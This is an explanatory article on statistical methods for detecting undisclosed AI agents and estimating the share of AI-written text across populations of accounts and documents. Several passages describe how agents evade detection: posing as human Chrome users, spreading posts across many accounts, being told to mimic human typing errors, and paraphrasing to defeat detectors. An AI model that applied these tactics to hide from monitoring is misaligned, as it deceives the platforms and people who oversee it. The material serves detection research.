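# Detecting undisclosed AI agents from population-level statistical signatures

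## What is an undisclosed AI agent, and what is a population-level signature?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions. An agent might read web pages, fill in forms, edit a wiki or place orders, with each step depending on the result of the last. It is undisclosed when the people or systems it deals with are not told that it is automated. A population-level signature is a statistical pattern visible in the records of many actors together, whether or not any one of them looks unusual. For example, if four hundred accounts with no apparent connection post a link to the same obscure web page within one minute, the pattern needs an explanation even though each post is unremarkable on its own.

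Thousands of undisclosed agents turned up on public wikis in 2026, and many commercial agents carry no label. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found no default disclosure behaviour described for 21. Seven publish stable identifiers that let a website verify their traffic. Six send websites nearly the same identification string as the Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their visits resemble a person's. The team did not test the products, so some of the 21 may disclose themselves in practice. The EU now requires more disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act, which covers chatbots and AI-made content, took effect in August 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. But disclosure rules are least effective against the operators who most want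 to hide, so observers have to infer the presence of those operators' agents.

### Bots, agents and the accounts in between

A bot is an account or client run by software. Older bots follow a fixed script that specifies in advance everything they will do, such as posting the local temperature every hour. With an LLM agent, the operator supplies a goal and the model works out the steps. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that an agent keep information from one interaction to the next, make plans of several steps, use outside tools, and be able to act without a person approving each step. This excludes traditional automation and chatbots that only answer questions. Staufer and colleagues set the threshold at three tool calls without help, plus the ability to change something on a computer. They also graded autonomy on five levels, from a user who directs everything to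 a user who only watches, though any cut-off on such a scale is a convention.

The distinction between bots and agents already causes problems in practice. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained several detectors to label web sessions only as "human" or "bot", and two of them labelled more than a third of real agent sessions "human". Some operators exploit the confusion by disguising bots as agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported that such bots visited one marketplace 414,210 times to attempt credential stuffing, which means trying stolen passwords in bulk. The same report described a real agent that posed as an ordinary desktop browser.

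A person who uses AI to write but posts the text herself is neither a bot nor an agent. For example, she might ask a chatbot to tidy up a restaurant review, and the result may match word for word what an agent would have posted. Analyzing the wording alone can at best show that a model wrote the review, not who decided to post it.

The hardest accounts to classify are those that a person runs some of the time and a model or script runs the rest. Researchers called these accounts "cyborgs" long before LLMs, and Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, quote an early definition, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". They point out that nobody has settled how much automation makes an account a cyborg. It is unclear, for example, whether the term covers a person who schedules tweets with Tweetdeck, or a BBC account that posts automatically and is occasionally checked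 by an editor. During the 2017 UK general election, some users volunteered their real profiles for political automation.

The LLM version of the problem appeared on Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a typical agent as waking at intervals of four hours or more to browse, when it might also post. Its owner could also prompt it to post at any moment, and a security hole let people post directly under any agent's name. One account's history could therefore mix posts the agent made on its own, posts its owner prompted, and posts written by a stranger.

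In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that no better tool will show, post by post, whether an agent acted on its own or under an operator's direction. For any post that an agent produced without direction, an operator could have written a private instruction (write about this topic, in the style of this community, at about this time) that would have led to the same post. Someone who sees only the text, the timing and the replies cannot tell which happened. They allow one partial exception. An agent that responds to a news event faster than any person could have typed an instruction probably acted alone, though a slow response is consistent with either explanation. Zerhoudi and colleagues hold that groups of accounts can still differ measurably even where no individual post can be classified.

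### Automated, undisclosed, coordinated, harmful

An actor can be automated, concealed, coordinated or harmful without being any of the other three, though news reports often conflate these terms. A Wikipedia bot that helps with routine administration, openly says it is a bot and works alone is only automated. A person who keeps a diary under an invented name conceals something without any automation. Football fans who all post in support of their team on match day are loosely coordinated but hide nothing. A man who abuses his neighbour online under his own name does harm without automation, concealment or coordination.

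Combinations are also common, and they do not correspond neatly to good and bad. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) treats authenticity and harmfulness as separate dimensions. Its example of hidden but harmless coordination is the Arab Spring, in which participants concealed their identities to escape government surveillance. Hate groups that organise openly are harmful but not hidden.

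The best-known term in this area, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, combines only two of the four properties. Facebook introduced it in 2018 for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A 2019 revision made fake accounts central to the definition. Neither version mentions automation, so a group of paid people using false profiles would qualify. The definition also excludes some coordinated campaigns. In June 2020, many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the campaign under this policy, because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook's users.

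*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that the field has had good results detecting coordination, but only limited results telling authentic from inauthentic coordination or harmless from harmful. The difficulty with harm is unsurprising, since harm depends partly on whose rules apply. For example, Google and Twitter took down accounts from Spamouflage, a propaganda campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement. Reddit found the campaign's material on its own site poor and one-sided, but did not treat it as a breach of its rules.

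### Four things to infer

An observer of a large population of accounts may want to know whether agents are present, how many there are, which accounts belong together, or who runs them. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the next.

The presence of an agent is often the easiest thing to establish. *Form Without Function* (2026), another analysis of Moltbook, describes an account with 58,995 actions and a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. No person works at that speed, so software was running the account. The timing doesn't show how many other accounts software was running.

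Prevalence is the share of a population, or of its activity, that comes from agents. Those two shares can differ widely. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments in a Moltbook dataset covering 55,932 agents. Prevalence also depends on what counts as an agent. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) estimated that between 9% and 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, a range that reflects the choice of what to count as much as uncertainty in the counting. The lower figure came from a model that was less sensitive to sophisticated bots.

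Investigators group accounts that behave alike, such as those that post the same links at the same time. These accounts may have a common controller, or they may belong to separate people who share an enthusiasm. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, warns that highly coordinated people can look automated, while a small and loosely coordinated set of bots may leave too little evidence to find. LLM agents with unrelated owners may well also write alike, because Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all the agents they examined rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

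Attribution means tying traces to a particular model, operator or company. Gorwa and Guilbeault consider it even harder than detection, because a careful operator can fake internet addresses and similar indicators. Identifying the model also doesn't identify the customer using it. There can be far fewer operators than agents. The site Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but roughly 17,000 human accounts ran them, about 88 agents each. Security researchers at the firm Wiz learned this from a database the site had left open, and nobody had worked it out from the posts.

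### Traces, null models and ground truth

All four inferences start from traces, which are any records an actor leaves, such as a timestamp, an edit, a link, an order or a mouse movement. Mannocci and colleagues explain that most methods for finding coordination start from traces because actors can misrepresent themselves and hide their intentions, but their actions are typically visible and impossible to falsify. Observers have access to different traces. A platform has sign-in emails, internet addresses and details of each user's browser, while an academic outside it generally has the public posts.

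A pattern in the traces means little without a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the suspected agents or coordination were absent. In the example of the four hundred links, if people normally find that page independently, a few each week, then four hundred in a minute is close to impossible by chance. But if a television presenter has just read the address out on air, the same burst is what one would expect from four hundred human viewers. A good null model therefore has to include the ordinary reasons why people do the same thing at once, such as news, habit and copying one another. Mannocci and colleagues report that research on coordination still lacks well-defined null models and that many methods use rules of thumb fitted to one platform and one task. This is a serious weakness, because a finding of "more similar than expected" is unreliable if the expectation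 is wrong.

Ground truth is independent knowledge of which actors are agents, or are coordinated. Without it, nobody can measure how often a test is wrong. Researchers on social bots have mostly relied on people to label accounts by eye, but people are poor at spotting the better bots. Researchers can instead produce the data themselves. Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which the model Claude operated a Chrome browser, so they knew for certain that an agent had produced them. These sessions cover a narrow range of agents, though, and agents with other models or software may behave differently.

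### Why most flagged accounts can be human

The false positive rate of a test is the share of human actors it wrongly flags as agents. The base rate is the share of all actors that are agents. People tend to look at a test's accuracy and forget the base rate, which can badly mislead them.

Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are agents, and a test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people.

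| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All accounts | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 58,500 accounts, and 9,000 of them are agents. That is about 15%. The other 85% are people, and a platform that suspended every flagged account would remove more than five people for each agent. In general, if p is the base rate, d the share of agents that the test detects and f the false positive rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

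P(agent | flagged) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Improving d hardly helps. A test that caught every agent, with the same 5% false positive rate, would raise the share of flagged accounts that are agents from 15% to 17%. Cutting f to 0.5% while leaving d at 90% would raise it to about 65%. The base rate matters just as much. If 20% of the accounts were agents, 82% of the accounts the original test flagged would be agents.

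Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for computer break-ins. He assumed a small installation producing a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He doubted any system could reach that rate, and thought staff would soon learn to ignore one that did not.

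The same arithmetic distorts simple counts. Someone who counted every flagged account in the table as an agent would report that 5.85% of accounts were agents, nearly six times the true share. An analyst who knows the test's error rates can correct the total, but the correction does not identify which flagged accounts are agents. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) contends that this mistake is widespread in research on social bots, and that studies that labeled every account above some score on Botometer, a popular bot-rating tool, as a "bot" were really studying false positives. That is a sweeping charge, but the table shows that even a test with respectable accuracy can produce this effect.

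### Where the older evidence comes from

Most of the experience with hidden automation comes from social platforms and financial markets, which both let software in early and keep dated records of what very large numbers of actors do. Websites had attracted attention earlier, when Tan and Kumar (2001), in *Discovery of Web Robot Sessions based on their Navigational Patterns*, tried to identify robots among visitors by how they moved from page to page. Nearly all the early bot studies are about Twitter because it encouraged outside developers to automate accounts and gave researchers access to its data. Cresci dates the first work aimed specifically at automated social accounts to January 2010. In markets, automation is lawful and common enough to have an official definition. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covers trading in which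 an algorithm sets such things as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Other traders have money at stake, but an order sent by a machine need not look any different to them.

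## Why can a crowd reveal agents that no single account reveals?

An agent that does only what many people also do gives an observer no reason to suspect it. But a large number of such agents can make those behaviors more common than they would be among people alone. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) makes the same point about unusual items in general. A single unusual item looks normal if it falls where normal items are dense, but many of them together make the data denser there than the normal items can explain. Detecting this surplus requires a lot of data and, more problematically, an accurate idea of how people behave when no agents are present.

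### A small surplus in a large total

Let P be the distribution of traces that people leave, Q the distribution that agents leave, and ε the prevalence of agents (the base rate, written p in the earlier formula for flagged accounts). An observer who can't tell the two apart sees the mixture

F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

Suppose 2% of human sessions on a website include a visit to the terms of service, compared with 10% of agent sessions. If agents account for 1% of sessions, the overall rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or 2.08%. That is 8 more such sessions in every 10,000 than if all sessions were human.

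Chance also moves the rate up and down. With n independent sessions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.02 × 0.98 / n), or 0.14/√n. The surplus of 0.08 percentage points equals three standard errors when n is about 276,000. With that many sessions, the measured surplus would still fall below three standard errors about half the time by chance. An observer who wanted an 80% chance of measuring a surplus above that threshold would need about 456,000 sessions. The number of sessions needed grows with the inverse square of prevalence, so if agents made up 0.1% of sessions instead of 1%, it would rise from 276,000 to 27.6 million.

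A large website can collect that many sessions in a day, and its owner could then be nearly certain that something besides ordinary human visits was present. But agents produced only 0.1 of the 2.08 percentage points of sessions with the feature, or about 5%. More data makes the surplus more certain but doesn't change the agents' share of these sessions, so any particular visitor who read the terms of service is still about 95% likely to be a person.

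### When more data stops helping

In the calculation, the observer knew the human rate exactly. Suppose she knows it only to within 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because she measured it last year or on a different website. The human rate could then be 2.1%, and an observed rate of 2.08% could occur without any agents. A billion sessions would reduce the sampling error to less than 0.0005 points, but the observation would still fit any prevalence from zero to about 2.2%, because the uncertainty in the human rate would still be 0.1 points. A more distinctive feature would help much more than a larger sample. If 60% of agents read the terms of service, agents at 1% prevalence would raise the observed rate by 0.58 points, well above the uncertainty.

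Geneticists have the same difficulty when they test thousands of genes at once for a link to a disease. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, explain that the scores of unaffected genes often have a different spread than theory predicts, so analysts rescale the scores using the observed spread. Even after rescaling, the choice of null model mattered a great deal. In data on 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients, the overall result had a probability of about 1 in 20,000 under a simulated normal distribution, but about 1 in 100 when Donoho and Jin built the null by shuffling the data.

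If the null comes from the population under study, any agents already there become part of the baseline for normal behavior. In simulations of groups of LLM agents, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a regularly updated baseline could miss an agent that turned hostile slowly, while a fixed one raised alarms about legitimate change.

### Correcting a count of flagged accounts

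A detector's verdict is just another feature that agents show more often than people do, so the same mixture applies to it. If the detector catches a share d of agents and wrongly flags a share f of people, the flagged share is εd + (1 − ε)f. Solving for ε gives a correction that epidemiologists, who use it to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test, call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

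ε = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

In the earlier example of 1,000,000 accounts, the test caught 90% of agents, wrongly flagged 5% of people, and flagged 5.85% of accounts in all. The correction gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 1%, the true prevalence. With a million accounts, the sampling error on this estimate is about 0.03 percentage points.

But suppose the test really flags 6% of people and the analyst believes it flags 5%. The test then flags 6.84% of accounts, and the formula returns 2.2%, more than double the true share of agents. If the test really flags only 4% of people, the formula returns a negative number. Errors in d, the share of agents the test catches, matter much less when agents are rare. If the test catches 80% of agents, not the assumed 90%, the estimate falls only from 1% to 0.88%. An analyst with limited time should therefore use most of it to check the test on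 people, ideally from the same platform and period. The same concern applies to estimates of how much published text AI has written, which the next section covers.

### Many traces from one source

So far, each session has counted as a single observation, unlinked to any other. An observer who knows that a hundred posts came from one account can do much better, though there was a dispute in 2023 over whether this is enough to make AI text detection work.

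Both sides of the dispute measure the difference between two sources by total variation (TV) distance, the largest gap between the two sources' probabilities for any event. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when nothing one produces could come from the other. If an observer can see only the terms-of-service page, the distance between people and agents is 0.10 − 0.02, or 0.08. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error rate for judging one item, when human and AI items are equally common, as ½(1 − TV). At a distance of 0.08, that is 46%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

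Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a related limit on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Random guessing scores 0.5, and at a distance of 0.2 no detector can score above 0.68. Catching 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones requires a distance of at least 0.89. They then argued that better models will write more like people, so the distance will shrink and detection will fail. As evidence, they sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in its output with those in real web text. The larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to the web text. This evidence is indirect, because merging words into five groups can hide differences, so the true distances may be much larger than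 the measured ones.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the inequality but not the pessimism. If an observer has n independent texts and knows that one source wrote them all, then the relevant distance is between whole collections of n texts, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. For sources a distance δ apart, they put the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of a at the order of

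(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − a))

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, detection takes roughly 300 texts. Some differences can be detected with fewer. If one in ten of an agent's posts contained something no person ever writes, δ would still be 0.1, but 30 posts would reveal the agent 96% of the time.

Evidence builds up quickly in the website example. Suppose the observer has 100 independent sessions from each account and flags every account that read the terms of service in at least six. This catches 94% of agents and 1.5% of people. At 1% prevalence, 38% of the flagged accounts are agents, up from 5% when she had one session from each account. With 200 sessions per account and a threshold of 11, about 80% of the flagged accounts are agents.

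Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real detectors. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it classified texts in pairs from the same source. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a second independent text would raise 73% to only about 81%, so some of the gain may have come from how the team constructed the pairs. Other detectors improved from around 50% to 90% as the passages got longer. Paraphrasing the AI text lowered performance by about 15%, though longer passages still helped.

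The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to whatever the observer judges as one item, and Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies when she can combine many items into one. In practice, she needs to know that the items share a source. A platform with an account's full history may know this, but a teacher with one essay doesn't. Even posts from one account may not share a source, because a person and a model can take turns running it. Posts can also depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed rises with such dependence, so an agent that writes about a single topic all week supplies less evidence than the number of its posts suggests.

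Human-like passages also make machine text harder to detect. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) treats machine text as a mixture in which some passages are indistinguishable from human writing, and proves that detection requires more sentences as the share of these passages grows. Under the 1/δ² rule, if half the sentences are human-like, the observer needs four times as many sentences as when none are.

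Without account names, the dilution is far worse. The distance between an all-human population and one with prevalence ε is only εδ, or 0.001 when prevalence is 1% and δ = 0.1. The observer needs about 3 million posts from the population, instead of 300 from one account, and learns only that agents are present somewhere. An operator can therefore make an agent much harder to detect by spreading its posts across many accounts.

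### Detecting agents too rare to name

Often an observer has a score for each account and expects nearly all the accounts to belong to people. The average score may not reveal a few agents because they hardly change it, and the highest scores may not reveal them because some people in a large population will score very high by chance. Higher criticism looks for more moderately high scores than would be expected if every account belonged to a person.

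The name comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole collection by comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance:

√N × (share significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

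For the psychologist this gives −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more would count as evidence. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) calculates the statistic at every level of α up to a chosen limit and takes the largest value, so nobody has to know in advance which level will show the evidence.

One of their simulations had 1,000,000 scores, of which 1,000 came from a second source. If each score stands for an account and the second source stands for agents, the people's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the agents' scores average 2.04. The expected numbers at three possible cutoffs are as follows.

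| Cutoff score | People above it | Agents above it | Surplus, in standard errors | Agents as a share of accounts above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 49,950 | 652 | 2.8 | 1.3% |
| 3.5 | 232 | 72 | 4.7 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 84% |

The evidence is strongest at a cutoff of around 3.5, well above the agents' average, because people become rare faster than agents do as the cutoff rises. Taking the largest of many values requires a stricter threshold than Tukey's 2. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, a refined version of the statistic that ignores the very smallest p-values had to reach about 3.3 for significance at the 5% level and about 4 at the 1% level. The statistic for the surplus at the 3.5 cutoff exceeds both thresholds. Yet three quarters of the accounts above that cutoff belong to people, and 928 of the 1,000 agents are below it, so the observer can be confident that agents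 are present but can't produce a usable list of them.

The statistician Yuri Ingster, and then Jin independently, proved exactly when such a minority can be detected as N becomes very large. Donoho and Jin write the prevalence as N^(−β), so a larger β means rarer agents, and the agents' average score as √(2r log N), so a larger r means more distinctive ones. For β between ½ and 1, any method fails if r is below the detection boundary:

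- β − ½, when β is at most ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾

Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary, even if the observer doesn't know β or r. Identifying individual agents requires much higher scores. An account with a typical agent's score is more likely to be an agent than a person only if that score is rare enough among people to outweigh the rarity of agents, which requires r to exceed β. For a population of a million, the formulas give these values.

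| Agents in 1,000,000 accounts | β | Average score needed to detect their presence | Average score needed to pick out a typical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The region between the last two columns is where a crowd reveals agents that no single account reveals. It is widest when there are hundreds of agents and narrows as they become very rare, because detecting the presence of four agents among a million accounts is nearly the same task as identifying them.

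The boundary is exact only as the population grows to infinity, and real populations can be far too small for it to be accurate. Donoho and Jin calculated one case in which the rare scores averaged about 1.2 in a population of a million, which is detectable in theory. The expected surplus was 1.6 standard errors, less than the 2.3 that the statistic typically reaches by chance. When they increased the population to ten billion and lowered the prevalence accordingly, the surplus was still below the chance level.

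The method doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derived the boundary for a much wider range of distributions and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) applies higher criticism to the reverse problem, a document that a model wrote except for a few sentences by a human editor. But the method needs a precise estimate of how often people get extreme scores. In the example, the only evidence of agents is the 72 extra accounts above 3.5. If 3.0 people in 10,000 scored that high, rather than the assumed 2.3, the same total would appear with no agents.

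### When nobody knows what the agents look like

The estimate of 1% prevalence on the website depends on knowing that 10% of agent sessions include the feature, which an observer who has never seen these agents doesn't know. If every agent session had the feature, a prevalence of 0.08% would be enough to raise the feature's overall rate from 2% to 2.08%. If 2.08% of agent sessions had it, the entire population could be agents. Any prevalence between 0.08% and 100% fits the data equally well if the feature's rate among agents is set to match.

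Blanchard and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Relabelling part of the human distribution as agent behaviour gives a larger prevalence with exactly the same predicted observations. The data set a minimum, which for the website is 1 − (1 − 0.0208)/(1 − 0.02), or 0.08%. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no method can give a useful upper limit that holds for every possible kind of agent, except in special cases such as traces that can take only finitely many values. From such data alone, observers can therefore become sure that agents are present but never that they are absent. If Q equals P, meaning that agent traces have the same distribution as human ones, then F equals P whatever the prevalence, and the minimum is zero.

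An upper limit on the share of agents requires some outside knowledge. One sufficient condition, which *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) calls irreducibility, is that the unknown distribution (agents' behavior) contains no share of the known one (people's behavior). In practice, people must do something that agents never, or almost never, do. Suppose 30% of people make a certain kind of typing error and no agent does. If the observed rate is 29.7%, then 1% of the population must be agents. A habit found only among agents would give just a minimum, because other agents may lack it. An operator can undermine the estimate by telling agents to make typing errors.

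*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) offers a looser condition, under which it can be enough to know what fraction of one kind of trace comes from the known source. If investigators independently checked the sessions with the terms-of-service feature and found that 95.2% were human, the prevalence would be 1 − 0.952 × 2.08/2, or about 1%. The check would have to be very accurate, because an error of one percentage point in the 95.2% would move the answer to about zero or about 2%.

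Unlike Blanchard and colleagues' imagined observer, an observer of LLM agents can partly learn Q, at least for common models with ordinary instructions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the designer of a text detector can query AI systems and learn what their output looks like. Querying works less well for agents whose operators have written private prompts to make them blend in, and those are often the agents an observer most wants to count.

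### Copies of one model

All the sample sizes above assume that traces are independent. Traces from agents that run on the same model may not be, since the agents share training and can respond to the same situation in the same way.

Suppose 1,000 agents each choose some option, such as a particular link, with probability 0.3. If they choose independently, the number choosing it will average 300, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 14.5. Now suppose that any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, a figure chosen for illustration. The variance is then

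1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 999 × 0.05)

and the standard deviation is about 103. The correlation between any two agents is too slight to notice, but there are nearly 500,000 pairs and their small agreements add up. It is as if on some occasions every copy had a 20% chance of choosing the link and on others 40%. The 1,000 agents carry about as much information on their average behaviour as 20 independent ones, and adding more copies would never raise that above 20.

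This correlation invalidates tests that assume independence. Such a test would put the probability of a count of 344 or more, three standard deviations above the mean, at about 1 in 1,000, but with the correlation it would occur roughly a third of the time. Correlation among people causes a similar problem. If the 276,000 website sessions had a pairwise correlation of only 0.0001, the standard error would be more than five times as large, and the surplus would shrink from three standard errors to about half of one. Donoho and Jin report that applying higher criticism directly to strongly correlated scores can give unsatisfactory results, though an analyst who knows the pattern of correlation can use it to make the test more sensitive.

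The same correlation can also reveal agents that each imitate people perfectly. Suppose the 1,000 agents are among 99,000 people who also choose the link with probability 0.3, independently of one another. The average count is 30,000 with or without the agents, so the surplus is zero and the mixture calculation does not detect the agents. But the variance of the count is about 50% higher than it would be for 100,000 independent people. An observer who watched around 70 separate choices of this kind would see the excess at about three standard errors. So when Q equals P, agents can still be detected if their joint behaviour differs from people's, but not by an observer who treats each trace separately.

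People are never fully independent, because they read the same news and copy one another. A pairwise correlation of just 0.000005 across all 100,000 people would produce the same excess variance with no agents present. High variance is therefore good evidence that accounts share some influence, but weak evidence that they share a model. To learn more, an observer has to find out which accounts vary together, using the pairwise tests that detect coordination.

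Even among known agents, a common influence can be hard to identify. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 32.9% of posts had the same title and body as another post. Agents might repeat each other because they read each other's posts or because their owners gave them similar prompts. The team recorded when agents mentioned particular tools and skills, then shuffled the timestamps 1,000 times as a null model. Mentions of harmless tools and tools with both good and bad uses clustered in time more than in the shuffled data, as copying would produce, but mentions of risky techniques did not. The team still did not rule out similar prompts, because the study was observational. Separating the two explanations would take an intervention, such as hiding some posts from half the agents and checking whether those agents made the same remarks anyway.

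## How can the share of machine activity be estimated without naming any account?

An analyst can estimate how much of a large body of text came from AI models without deciding who wrote any one piece of it. One method counts the texts a detector flags and corrects the total for the detector's errors, using the Rogan–Gladen formula. Two others count words instead of using a detector. All three measure AI-written text, not agents, and much of that text comes from people who asked a chatbot for help and posted the result themselves. But they show how well population-level estimation works on millions of real documents.

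### Fitting a corpus as a mixture

Peer reviews are a convenient case because reviewers follow known instructions and conferences have years of reviews from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) took about 40,000 reviews written between 2018 and 2022 for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They then had an LLM review papers using the conference's review questions. For each adjective, leaving out technical terms, they calculated the share of human sentences and of AI sentences that contained it. Adjectives gave more stable results than other parts of speech.

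These shares give the probability of a sentence's adjectives if a person wrote it, P(x), and if the model did, Q(x). Each is the product of the probabilities that the adjectives in the sentence would be present and that all the others would be absent. If a share s of the sentences in a new set of reviews came from a model, the log-likelihood of the set is

Σ log[(1 − s)P(x) + sQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. The estimate is the value of s that makes the sum largest, which is the share that makes the observed sentences most probable.

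With a single adjective, this method reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula, with the adjective in place of the detector. Suppose an adjective occurs in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences and 0.29% of the new sentences. Then the AI share, s, is (0.29 − 0.1) / (2 − 0.1), or 10%. Using hundreds of adjectives makes the estimate more precise, and the analyst still doesn't have to classify any sentence.

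Multiplying the probabilities treats adjectives as independent, which they aren't, so the team tested the method on mixtures with known answers. They blended held-out human and AI reviews, with AI shares from 0% to 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and within 2.4 for CoRL, a robotics conference left out of the fitting entirely. The best ordinary detector they compared had errors of 6.2 points on familiar reviews and 11.2 on unfamiliar ones.

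In real reviews, the estimated AI share at ICLR rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT to 10.6% a year later. At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, it was 16.9%, though there were no earlier reviews for comparison. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise. In tests of what the method counts as AI text, the estimate barely changed when ChatGPT only corrected the spelling and grammar of old human reviews. When a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the method counted the result as AI text, so the 10.6% could include reviews by people who had read the paper and formed their own opinions.

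*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases. The AI share of complaint text was 17.7% by August 2024. In the third quarter of that year, the share was 23.8% in corporate press releases on Newswire and 13.7% in UN press releases. In small firms' job postings in October 2023, it was 14.1% for firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

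In this team's tests on complaints and press releases, the method always overestimated the share of AI text, by between 1.5 and 3.3 percentage points. It estimated 2.5% for a set of UN releases that contained no AI text, so the 3.1% reported for the UN in early 2023 is hardly evidence of any use. This error is too small to explain the later figures.

### Counting excess words

The mixture method depends on its AI examples resembling what people's chatbots wrote. Two teams that used this method on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 35% and 18%. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) attributes the gap to the choice of prompts and models. The excess-word method avoids this problem because it uses no AI examples. It is modeled on studies that estimated deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic by comparing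 total deaths with the number predicted from earlier years.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues searched 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they predicted the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it by extending its 2021–2022 trend to 2024. If a word had been declining, they held the prediction at its 2022 level, which makes any excess over the prediction smaller. "Delves" was 28 times as common as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

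New vocabulary can have other causes, such as the pandemic. In 2021, 190 words were in clear excess, nearly all of them related to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words were in clear excess, and 379 of them were style words such as "crucial", which a new disease or discovery would not make scientists use more often.

Combining words raises the minimum estimate, because an abstract without "potential" may contain another marker. The share of abstracts with at least one word from a list of 291 rare markers was 13.6 percentage points higher than predicted. For a separate list of ten common words, the difference was 13.4 points. The team estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024.

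The true share could be far higher, since some AI-edited abstracts contain no listed word and others would have contained one anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues corrected for the second of these. In December 2025, "these" occurred in 50% of abstracts, against 33% predicted. Only the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word could show a surplus, so the minimum share of AI use is 17/67, or 25%, rather than 17%. In general, it is

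(observed − predicted) / (1 − predicted)

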